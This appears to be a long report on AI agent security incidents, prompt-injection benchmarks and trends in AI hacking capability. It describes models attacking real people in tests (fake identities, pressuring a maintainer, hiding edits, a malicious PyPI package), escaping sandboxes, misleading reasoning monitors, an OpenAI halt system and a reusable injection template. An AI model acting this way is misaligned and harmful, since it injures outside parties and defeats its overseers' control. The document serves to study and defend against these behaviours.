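The episode supports the comparison with insiders more directly than the attack on Hugging Face does, because the agents gained the kind of access that a thief or saboteur inside a developer would want. They also used work other agents had done days before. Unlike a dishonest employee, whose knowledge leaves with them when they are fired, an agent that is shut down may leave its notes and keys for the next one to find. METR's investigation did not cover these events, so the only public account comes from OpenAI.

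### Mythos 5 in the British evaluation

The false bug report that an agent posted during AISI's hacking tests was part of a longer campaign. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

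In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone objected in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no sign of actual harm.

AISI had deliberately given the agent internet access, so it didn't escape from anything. AISI had also switched off the developer's filters against hacking, and did both to measure what the model could do at its best. A mistake in some of the prompts made the task look impossible by legitimate means. But the model sometimes behaved this way even when it had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

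How far Mythos 5 believed it was attacking real people is disputed. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes reasoning in which the model decided that the website hosting the project was probably real. But the model still seems to have concluded that the developers were part of the exercise.

Anthropic and AISI published further findings on 23 October. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Anthropic restarted the run repeatedly from one point in the transcript. Mythos 5 launched the attack in 83 percent of these replays, compared with 0 to 13 percent for three other models. AISI found that Mythos 5 often continued after repeated notice that its targets were real people with no part in the test, even while acknowledging that it might harm them. Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World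 Harm in July Attack*, reports that Anthropic called the behaviour severe.

Anthropic also found four incidents in its own hacking tests. In each, the model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access. In one incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the site used in the LiteLLM attack. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used passwords leaked from one of them to get into a security company's database.

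Anthropic first described these cases as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation, but it later withdrew that judgement. When researchers edited the PyPI transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 mostly carried on, and only unambiguous proof stopped it. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

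Other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 knew that it was attacking a real company but assumed that it had permission, and it went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that it lacked permission. That is closer to an honest mistake. Clearer instructions could prevent many such attacks, though they would help less with Mythos 5.

### How often models leave the sandbox

Sandbox tests of Anthropic's successive Mythos models suggest rapid improvement. Mythos 5 used credentials or files placed outside its sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 percent, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 percent.

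These artificial scenarios put something forbidden within the model's reach to see whether the model would take it. Most ordinary jobs don't offer that opportunity. The figures are therefore better for comparing models than for predicting incidents, and a rate of 3.1 percent doesn't mean that three in every hundred working agents will leave their sandboxes.

Even the comparison is uncertain, because models can suspect they are being tested. A model that expects someone to check its work has a reason to behave well, so if newer models are better at recognising tests, some of the fall may come from that rather than from better conduct in general. Suspicion can also make a model behave worse, as when Mythos 5 used the idea of a simulation to justify its attacks.

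Anthropic ran into this problem when it built a simulated hacking task that had no permitted solution. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 did so about 30 percent of the time. The two newer models did harm only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about what the results imply for the real internet. The newer models are probably safer, since several tests point the same way, but nobody can yet say by how much.

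### Pauses, isolation and the 35-second halt

OpenAI first responded by pausing a major form of training for two weeks in August on models it meant to release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It also expanded its monitoring, which adds about 20 percent to the computing power used by the activity it watches. OpenAI expects staff to pause the work if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

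In September a research model exploited a configuration mistake to get limited internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. A monitoring model caught it, as The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again and resumed on 1 October with internet access cut off. Soon after the incident, it cancelled the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Astra had been less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more inclined to go ahead without permission.

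According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company now trains its frontier models in a sandbox inside a virtual machine, on a cluster cut off from the internet. It also has teams of its strongest models constantly try to escape or to contact agents they shouldn't be able to reach. A model needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. OpenAI accepts that these requirements slow it down.

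A system called Control Room can stop any research job. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains how it works:

1. Each job gets an identification number when it starts. A job that uses agents must also have an approved safety case, a written argument with evidence that it is safe.
2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room that the job still has permission.
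3. If a monitor or a researcher orders a halt, Control Room withdraws the permission, and the model produces nothing more for that job.

This takes at most 35 seconds, because the system briefly stores recent permissions to cope with the volume of requests. If Control Room itself fails, every request is refused. The design sensibly doesn't rely on the job to stop itself, since agents may have interfered with it.

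CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the 35 seconds start only once someone has decided to stop. Staff who saw the first alert on 27 June let the evaluation continue, and more than three weeks passed before OpenAI understood what its agents were doing. Better monitoring would have helped more than a faster halt, and the September incident suggests that OpenAI's monitoring has since improved.

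But a model's reasoning can mislead a monitor that reads it. Anthropic tested its new monitors on its own incidents and found that the monitors that review reasoning afterwards would have missed the PyPI attack, because Mythos 5's reasoning led them to judge that nothing was real. Its live monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour.

### Were these ordinary security failures?

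A sceptic can explain nearly all of this without treating agents as a new kind of threat. OpenAI gave thousands of agents the same login and let them share a flawed service. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) points out that the internet connection in Anthropic's incidents was open because of how someone had set up the test. AISI had left its own connection open on purpose. All three organisations had told models to hack something and had turned off safeguards that customers' models have. Security engineers have known for decades that a program should get only the access it needs and that test systems should be isolated. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented its incidents.

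OpenAI's follow-up experiments also support the sceptic's case. Models were more than a hundred times less likely to attack out-of-scope systems in ExploitGym when they ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI gives its customers. Pinsent Masons reports that some commentators wondered whether the incidents were publicity stunts, but this is hard to believe of the Hugging Face attack, because the victim announced it before OpenAI knew of its own involvement.

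Poor isolation gave the agents their opportunities, as the sceptic says, but it doesn't explain why they took them. In the replays of AISI's test, four models faced the same situation and one attacked far more often than the others, so the difference lies in the models. Not all the barriers were missing or misconfigured, either. OpenAI had tried to keep its agents off the internet, but they got through by finding previously unknown flaws. A company can't list such flaws in advance, so it can't correct them the way it corrects a careless setting.

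However, no agent in the worst incidents stole its developer's weights or pursued a long-term plan of its own, which leaves a gap in the evidence. Those incidents all happened in hacking tests, where the agents were trying to finish assigned tasks. Lesser misbehaviour is more widespread, since METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. One of the Hugging Face investigators, writing in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls that attack a major warning shot and perhaps the last, though the claim that it may be the last is harder to support.

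Agents are also easiest to isolate when they need the least access. A developer can train and test a model without the internet, though more slowly, but an agent that maintains the company's code needs access to that code. OpenAI acknowledges that as models gain access, it must rely less on sandboxes and more on the models' good behaviour and on checks built into the systems around them. The case for treating agents as the main threat therefore gets stronger as they take over more of the developer's work, unless their behaviour becomes reliable at least as quickly.

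## Do more capable models resist prompt injection better?

If a model could always tell its user's instructions from a stranger's, hijacking would be a much smaller threat, and nobody would have to redesign the agents around it. Greater general capability could help or hurt. A more capable model should be better at recognizing that a newsletter has no authority to give it orders, but it is also better at following instructions, and it can carry out a planted one that would have been too difficult for a weaker model. We need measurements to tell which effect is larger.

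Across the field, a model's general capability only weakly predicts how well it resists prompt injection. In one test, a very capable model did far worse than a cheaper one from the same company. However, injections succeed far less often against recent models from some developers, above all Anthropic, than they did against those models' predecessors in the same tests.

The tests also differ in who attacks, how many tries the attacker gets and what counts as success. A model with an 8 percent attack success rate on one benchmark and a successor with a 2 percent rate on another may be equally easy to hijack, so these rates are mainly useful for comparing models on the same test.

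### Two public contests

Gray Swan, a company that organises contests in breaking AI models, ran the larger of the two in March and April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against agents running on 22 models, for $171,800 in prizes. Each of the 44 scenarios gave the agent simulated tools and a rule that the attackers tried to make it break. In one, a shopping assistant had access to its user's age, 14, and attackers tried to get it to buy a gun. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model broke a rule at least once in every type of scenario.

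The organisers compared each model's vulnerability with its score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. More capable models tended to be somewhat harder to attack, but this pattern did not hold reliably for individual models. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini had similar capabilities but very different robustness. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o and scored better on capability tests, but was not correspondingly harder to attack.

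This is only indirect evidence about prompt injection, because the contest mixed two kinds of attack. In some attempts the attacker was the agent's own user, which is closer to jailbreaking. In others the attacker hid instructions in material the agent read. Hidden instructions worked in 27.1 percent of sessions, compared with 5.7 percent for attacks by the user.

Gray Swan's later contest, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, which CAISI helped to analyse, tested only hidden instructions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains the full results. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. An attack usually counted as successful only if it made the agent do something harmful and left no sign of this in the agent's final reply. For example, a fake marketing email could make an assistant mark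 a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary, so that the user would miss the deadline.

Attack success rates ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks on more capable models tended to succeed less often, with a correlation of -0.31 between success rate and capability, again measured by GPQA. A correlation at least this strong would appear by chance about three times in ten if the two were unrelated. With only 13 models, the data are compatible with correlations from about -0.74, which would mean that capability is strongly protective, to about +0.29, which would mean that it is mildly harmful. The contest is therefore weak evidence that capability helps, and it is not evidence that capability has no effect.

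The company that trained a model seems to matter more than the model's capability. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Chinese model Kimi K2 both scored around 85 percent on GPQA, but attackers succeeded 8.5 percent of the time against Gemini and 4.8 percent against Kimi. Among Anthropic's models, resistance rose with capability, with attackers succeeding 1.3 percent of the time against Haiku 4.5, 1.0 percent against Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5 percent against Opus 4.5. Models from one company probably have similar safety training, so this comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of capability. However, it involves only three models, and a company may work hardest on its flagship.

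Dziemian and colleagues then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model in the contest and on two others. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44 to 81 percent of the time on the other models in the contest, depending on the model. Attacks that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker who gets past the most resistant model can therefore expect the same attack to work on many others, but practising on a weak, downloadable model is poor preparation for attacking a strong one.

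*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) also found that attacks tuned on small open models failed to transfer to GPT-5. Among the AI models used to write the injections, stronger models wrote more effective ones, except when their safety training made them refuse. Progress in AI therefore improves attackers' tools as well as the models they attack.

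The reruns also show some improvement between generations. The attacks worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro 45 percent of the time and on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, 16 percent of the time. This comparison slightly favors the newer model, because the collection included attacks developed against Gemini 2.5 Pro but none developed against Gemini 3 Pro.

The contest gave attackers advantages they usually lack in practice: they could read the agent's conversation up to that point, and they knew which action they had to cause. Most of the models also ran with extended reasoning switched off. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks, not an estimate of how often attacks succeed in everyday use.

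### The wrapper and the attacker's goal

Both contests tested agents in settings the organisers had built. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) instead gave 19 models longer jobs in a real command line, such as repairing software or deploying a system, and planted instructions in the files and program output the agents would read. Without defences, attacks succeeded in 19.6 percent of runs on average. Attack success again correlated weakly with capability (-0.28), measured this time by a general knowledge test called MMLU-Pro.

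A more capable agent can be easier to hijack. Attackers hijacked OpenAI's GPT-5 in 26.3 percent of runs, compared with 8.4 percent for the much smaller GPT-5-Nano. GPT-5 often took a planted instruction for a legitimate preliminary step, carried it out, and then did what the user had asked. It completed the user's task in 94.3 percent of the attacked runs, so most users would have had little reason to complain, whereas a weaker agent that gets confused and fails is easier to notice.

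The lowest rate in the benchmark, 3.2 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, should not count as a success for the model. Its runs hit a spending limit and stopped early, so it may not have reached the injected instructions.

Whether an attack works also depends on the program around the model. Nguyen and colleagues took 456 attacks that had worked in their own simple agent program and repeated them in two commercial ones, Claude Code and Codex CLI, with the same model and task. Only 22.4 percent worked again. Some of the others would probably have failed even if repeated in the original program, since an attack that works once doesn't always work again. But the models that were easiest to attack in the first program were not always the easiest in the others, so a ranking of models from one program may not hold in another.

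Rankings also depend on the attacker's goal. Suppose a user asks an assistant to write a public announcement of a workshop from some planning notes, and an attacker can add a line to the notes. The attacker could tell the assistant to forget the announcement and print "HACKED", or to give the starting time as 11 a.m. instead of the 10 a.m. in the notes. The second instruction looks like part of the job. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of goal on seven models, along with a third kind in which the answer stays on topic but does harm, for instance by including the organiser's private phone number. The table gives the share of tasks in which at least one of three attempts worked.

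| Model | Unrelated goal | Wrong answer | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.3% | 9.6% | 4.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.4% | 33.0% | 13.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.9% | 35.7% | 12.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.1% | 36.2% | 14.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.4% | 19.2% | 4.1% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 3.2% | 36.7% | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 15.5% | 51.3% | 32.8% |

Claude Opus 5 ranks fifth of seven on unrelated goals, second on wrong answers and first on harmful ones. GPT-5.6 Sol looked almost immune when tested with unrelated goals, but attackers got a wrong answer out of it on a third of the tasks. Meta trained Meta-SecAlign-70B specifically to resist prompt injection, but it seems to have learned mainly to reject instructions that obviously don't belong.

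The table doesn't compare companies fairly, because GPT-5.6 Sol ran with its reasoning off, while Opus 5 and several others ran with a little. Every model also faced the same attacks, with no attempt to adapt them, so a determined attacker would probably do better against any of these models than the table shows.

Many of the wrong answers would do little damage, such as naming one adrenal hormone instead of two. Others would matter to an AI developer. For example, one planted instruction made the model complete a program with a line that turns off the check on a server's security certificate. On those coding tasks, planted instructions with harmful goals succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 49.5 percent of the time, while those with unrelated goals never did. A research agent that reports a slightly false result or writes a slightly unsafe line of code could cause trouble for a long time because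 its work still looks finished.

### The developers' own figures

Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures on prompt injection. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.2 included some results but did not separate them by type of agent, according to VentureBeat.

Anthropic's *System Card* (July 2026) for Claude Opus 5 uses 1,130 attacks from a newer Gray Swan contest. The chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts was 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8 and 2.0 percent for Opus 5. The most resistant model from another company, Muse Spark, had a rate of 16.5 percent. Within the GPT-5.6 family, more capable models were more resistant, with rates of 20.0 percent for Sol, 30.4 percent for Terra and 43.9 percent for Luna. But Sol improved only slightly on its predecessor, GPT-5.5, which had a rate of 20.8 percent.

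Anthropic helped build this benchmark and ran the comparison itself. After the Arena contest, Gray Swan gave each company the attacks that had succeeded against its models. Sharing these attacks is a sensible way to improve the models, but it makes later tests in the same style less independent.

A fixed list of attacks also becomes a less useful test over time. In 2025, most models broke nearly every rule in the first Gray Swan benchmark within 10 to 100 attempts. Anthropic has now stopped reporting that benchmark because its models had scored close to perfect for several releases. The old attacks no longer work on those models, which is progress, but new ones still might.

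Anthropic therefore also runs tests in which attackers adapt to the target. In the browser test, professional attackers had ten tries in each of 129 scenarios. The table shows how many scenarios had at least one successful try when the models used extended reasoning.

| Model | No safeguards | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81 | 1 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 71 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 11 | 0 |
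| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9 | 0 |

The widely reported result that no attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 scenarios thus reflects both the model and its safeguards. The test used auto mode's check on the agent's actions together with a detector for planted instructions in whatever the agent reads. Without these safeguards, attacks succeeded in 11 scenarios. Zero in 129 is a good result, but the protected system could still have a real weakness. If 2 percent of all such scenarios were vulnerable, a sample of 129 would miss them about 7 percent of the time. Outside this test, auto mode has failed against Rehberger's disguised files.

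Mythos 5 doesn't fit the expectation that more capable models resist prompt injection better. It was among Anthropic's most capable models, but without safeguards, attacks succeeded against it in 71 scenarios, compared with nine for the cheaper Sonnet 5. In the coding test, though, only 0.45 percent of attempts on Mythos 5 succeeded, about as few as on Sonnet 5. Resistance in one setting evidently doesn't always carry over to another.

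*Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the Fable 5.1 system card, reports that resistance to hidden instructions improved again with that model. In November, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, which Mowshowitz (2026) calls the world's most powerful model in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Given Mythos 5's result in the browser test, that doesn't imply Mythos 5.2 resists injection best. The same caution applies to the newest models from OpenAI and Google, so each release needs to be tested separately, with and without safeguards.

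### Why a hundred tries are worth less than they seem

Attackers can usually try again after a failure. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack succeeded 4.7 percent of the time on a Gray Swan benchmark, and that the success rate rose to 33.6 percent with ten attempts and 63 percent with a hundred.

If every attempt had the same chance of success, independent of the others, the probability of at least one success in n attempts would be:

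1 - (1 - 0.047)^n

That gives 38 percent after ten attempts, close to the measured figure, and 99 percent after a hundred, which is far above it.

The formula goes wrong because 4.7 percent is an average over easy and hard cases. Suppose that in 63 percent of cases an attacker has a 7.5 percent chance on each try, and that in the other 37 percent no attack works. The average chance on the first try is 0.63 × 7.5, or 4.7 percent. After ten tries, the attacker has succeeded in 34 percent of all cases. After a hundred, the attacker has succeeded in nearly all the vulnerable cases, and the total levels off at 63 percent. This simple assumption reproduces all three measurements almost exactly.

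This must be a simplification, since some of the cases that survived a hundred attempts would presumably fail by the thousandth, or against a better attacker. Attempts also resemble one another, so a model that rejects one version of a trick will probably reject a slightly reworded one. Both effects make the total lower than the formula predicts.

According to VentureBeat, Anthropic reported in February 2026 that a single prompt injection attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8 percent of the time without safeguards, and that 78.6 percent of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, the figure after 200 attempts was 57.1 percent. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate without safeguards would have passed 98 percent after 20 attempts.

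A low success rate per attempt in a system card can mean that every task is slightly risky, or that most tasks are safe and a few are easy to attack. In Anthropic's coding test, attackers succeeded in 0.56 percent of attempts on Opus 5 with reasoning on, but with 200 attempts at each of the 40 scenarios, they broke 13 at least once. A developer whose agents do one of those 13 tasks all day would learn little about their risk from the average.

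Whether an attacker can make 200 attempts depends on the target. A company may notice 200 strange emails to the same assistant, but it is much less likely to notice 200 attempts spread over web pages that its agents visit.

### Counting successful attacks

Even a real fall in the success rate doesn't guarantee fewer hijackings, because agents keep reading more. The expected damage over a period is the product of four numbers:

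damage = inputs read × share that carry an attack × success rate × damage per success

Suppose a company's agents read one million outside documents a month, and one in 10,000 contains a planted instruction. If 5 percent of those 100 attacks succeed, the company has five hijackings a month. Now suppose that better models cut the success rate to 0.5 percent, but the company comes to rely on its agents so much that they read a hundred times as many documents. They then encounter 10,000 attacks a month, and 50 succeed, so the company has ten times as many hijackings even though each attack is a tenth as likely to work.

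The hundredfold increase is an assumption chosen to make the arithmetic easy. Whether successful attacks become more common depends on whether the amount agents read grows faster than the attack success rate falls, and that rate falls at very different speeds in different tests. Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, with reasoning on and no safeguards, it fell about thirteenfold for agents that operate a computer's screen and about eightfold in the browser test. On the Gray Swan attacks, the chance of a success within 15 attempts fell less than threefold. A company that doubled its agents' reading during that time would have fewer successful attacks by all three measures, and one that increased it fivefold would have fewer by the first two.

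The share of inputs that carry an attack won't stay fixed either. Attackers may give up on targets they rarely compromise, which would make better models more useful than the calculation suggests. But more attackers may also appear as agents gain access to things worth stealing, and Google's survey of public web pages already found that malicious injections were increasing.

Damage per success is the hardest of the four numbers to estimate, and for an AI developer it is the most important. A hijacked agent that can publish software or change a training script might do more harm than a thousand that can only summarise papers, and an average over all agents would hide that difference. It makes more sense to do the calculation separately for each kind of agent and to worry most about the few with dangerous permissions.

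The calculation also leaves out how successes cluster. Thousands of agents may run on the same model, so an instruction that fools one has a good chance of fooling the rest. In the Arena contest, one template, which told the model it was inside a simulated "holodeck", worked with only small changes in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A trick that has failed tends to keep failing when it is repeated, but one that works can succeed many times in quick succession. A company that expected five scattered hijackings a month might therefore see none for a year and then 60 in a day.

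### Is the problem nearly solved?

The optimistic case rests mostly on Opus 5. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* contrasts the model's result, no successful attacks in 129 scenarios, with OpenAI's admission in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved. Both can be true, because attacks could become rare without becoming impossible. Anthropic measured how often they worked in a particular set of trials, while OpenAI was talking about whether anyone can rule them out.

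Successful attacks may be rare enough for an ordinary user of a well-protected browser agent. There is fairly strong evidence, at least for Anthropic's products, that a good model with good safeguards now stops most attackers. The company's tests let attackers adapt and try repeatedly, which is a much tougher test than a list of old attacks.

There are three reasons not to call the problem nearly solved. In October 2025, tests by Nasr and colleagues showed that defences that had looked this good failed against attacks designed specifically for them. The results of Gong and colleagues suggest that many current tests measure the wrong kind of failure, since Opus 5 itself gave the attacker's wrong answer on 19.2 percent of tasks. And in the Arena contest, the number of successful attacks on each model kept rising roughly in line with the number of attempts, when it would have levelled off if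 attackers had been running out of ideas.

That last result comes from the models of late 2025, and a similar contest might turn out differently today. Gong and colleagues did not test Opus 5 with auto mode, which might have blocked some of the harmful actions. Auto mode would be less likely to block an announcement with the wrong starting time, because the user asked for the announcement.

Studies so far can't show clearly whether capability itself helps models resist prompt injection, because they compare finished models. A company's most capable model usually also has its newest safety training, and outsiders can't separate the effects of the two. A developer could do so by giving models of different sizes the same training against injection, running them in the same agent program, and allowing attackers who had never seen the models the same number of attempts on each. If attacks still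 succeeded less often against the larger models, the difference would be due to capability. GPQA would be a poor measure of capability here, because answering science questions has little to do with working out who wrote a sentence and whether that person has any authority.

Testing whether the problem is nearly solved would require an open contest on the actual products, lasting months, with prizes large enough to attract the best attackers. An independent body should run it, and the attackers should be free to use the strongest AI models and to pursue subtle goals as well as obvious ones. The contest should track how many new scenarios attackers succeed in with each additional thousand attempts. If that number dropped to nearly zero and stayed there after someone published a new kind of attack, there would be a strong case that the problem is nearly solved.

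Even that would cover only half of the exposure calculation. The other half requires data from real use: how many outside inputs a company's agents read, how many of those carried an attack, and how many attacks worked. Companies that run large numbers of agents could collect much of this by planting harmless test instructions in a random sample of what their agents read and counting how often the agents obey. This would cover only the tricks the testers thought of, but it would test agents doing real work with their real permissions. A developer could then see whether the success rate was changing faster than the amount its agents read.

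## Do AI hacking skills help attackers or defenders more?

Planting an instruction for an AI agent to read takes little hacking skill, but most other attacks on an AI developer take a lot. Stealing a model's weights requires access to the servers that hold them, and sabotage requires access to the training code or the release process. RAND bases each of its security levels on attackers with a given operational capacity, so if AI makes hacking skill easier to get, a company can become less protected even if it keeps all its controls.

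Suppose an attacker has a 30 percent chance of getting through any one layer of a company's defences, and the layers fail independently. The attacker then gets through two layers 9 percent of the time. If an AI model raises the chance per layer to 70 percent, the attacker gets through both layers 49 percent of the time, and the company would need seven layers to get back below 9 percent. These numbers are illustrative, but RAND's estimates for exploiting a single zero-day differ by about this much between a lone professional hacker and a criminal syndicate.

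Defenders can use the same models as attackers to find weak layers and repair them first. If attackers gain more from AI, criminals as well as states will be able to carry out theft and tampering. If defenders gain more, attackers will have to rely more on hijacked agents and insiders.

### How fast the skill is growing

AISI tests models on hacking exercises and estimates how long each exercise would take a human expert. From the results it calculates a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes 80 percent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 this was 16 minutes. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that the best models' horizon was doubling every 8 months, then revised the doubling time to 4.7 months in February 2026. The horizon would almost triple in a year at the first rate and grow almost sixfold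 at the second. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both released in the spring of 2026, exceeded both trends.

In these exercises the model has up to 2.5 million tokens to find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained target. It has no wider network to cross, and nobody is defending the target. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the exercises can no longer measure how good the best models are. The doubling time seems fairly reliable. Leaving out any one of the earlier models gives a figure between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and the research firm Lyptus, working with ten security professionals, estimated 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

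Lyptus also found that the same model can complete longer tasks when it is given more tokens. GPT-5.3 Codex could complete three-hour tasks about half the time with two million tokens, and ten-hour tasks at about the same rate with ten million. A well-funded attacker can therefore do more with a model than a typical test suggests.

AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks, are closer to a real attack. The first, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert around 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, the builders have planted the flaws it needs, and there are no active defenders. A later version of Mythos Preview finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. It was also the first model to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

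AISI then built harder ranges. One of them, Zero Energy, simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, which makes it the public test that most resembles an attack on an AI developer. It has stronger security controls and no planted route in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did not succeed in any of its runs.

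In the test described in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), each model got a computer with network access and was told to take administrative control of the research department's Windows systems. It had no passwords or hints, and it had to devise new techniques and build some of its own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

The $168 is well within the $1,000 that RAND allows an amateur, but it doesn't mean an amateur could break into an AI developer for that amount. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection on its machines but no security team, human or AI, to respond to alerts. One of the Windows features that protect stored passwords was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked recent updates. A misconfigured router also let the models reach internal services directly, without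 first breaking in from outside.

The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling". That is a reasonable claim about the models' skill, since a larger budget or a human guide could improve the results. But the models could succeed less often against a real company that has people watching its network.

### Writing exploits and finding flaws

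A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is the code or method that uses it. Finding vulnerabilities and building exploits are separate skills, and most benchmarks measure exploit building.

Mythos 5 is clearly better at hacking than Claude Opus 4.8. On CyScenarioBench, a test by the security firm Irregular in which a model must complete an entire attack, Mythos 5 succeeded in 36.7 percent of runs, Mythos Preview in 29.2 percent and Opus 4.8 in 16.6 percent. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports these figures and quotes Anthropic's description of Mythos 5 as "far ahead" of Opus 4.8 on tests of skills such as exploit development. GPT-6 Astra has since reached 59 percent on CyScenarioBench, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

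Benchmarks that test only exploit writing don't measure how well a model finds flaws. ExploitBench gives the model descriptions of 41 flaws in the engine that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser, and the model has to exploit them with the standard protections on. ExploitGym, the test that OpenAI's agents were taking when they attacked Hugging Face, also describes the flaws but switches those protections off. A high score on either shows what an attacker could do with a flaw someone has already found. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that GPT-6 Astra now scores 100 percent on ExploitBench. That benchmark therefore can't measure any further progress.

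The newest figure for finding flaws comes from Anthropic. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6 percent of 1,829 previously published vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3 percent for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. The share it missed was little more than half the share Opus 5.5 missed. The article doesn't specify how much code the model had to search for each flaw, which affects how impressive the result is. The model may also have read about some of these public vulnerabilities in training, and a rediscovery rate doesn't count false alarms.

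Irregular's FrontierCyber test covers new flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63 percent of the easy challenges, 30 percent of the medium ones and 39 percent of the hard ones, compared with 14, 15 and 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any "Elite" challenges. AISI has found cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability, so scores need to be checked for it.

### Has the industry exaggerated?

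Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of its hacking skills. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into an index and concluded that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months, while GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had thought Anthropic was exaggerating, because GPT-5.5 seemed about as good and its release caused no catastrophe. Part of the confusion came from early comparisons that used a weaker version of Mythos Preview, and from tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

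The evidence on finding flaws is more ambiguous. Epoch AI found that 21 large organisations published 142 percent more serious vulnerabilities in April 2026 than the 2025 average, and 262 percent more in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of its models to look for flaws, and older models might have found many of the same ones if someone had spent as much on them. When the maintainers of the software curl tried Mythos Preview, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, though curl is unusually well audited and several AI scanners had already checked it.

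Defenders mostly need to find flaws, while attackers also need to exploit them, so a large improvement in writing exploits seems to help attackers more. But it also helps defenders, because a model that can write an exploit can prove that a suspected flaw is real. This saves engineers from investigating hundreds of plausible but mistaken reports.

### The defender's case

A company that writes its own software can give a model all of the source code, test the vulnerabilities it reports, and fix them before anyone outside knows. An outsider attacking a private system usually has to work without the code. The defender may also have a better model, because AI developers often give selected companies early access.

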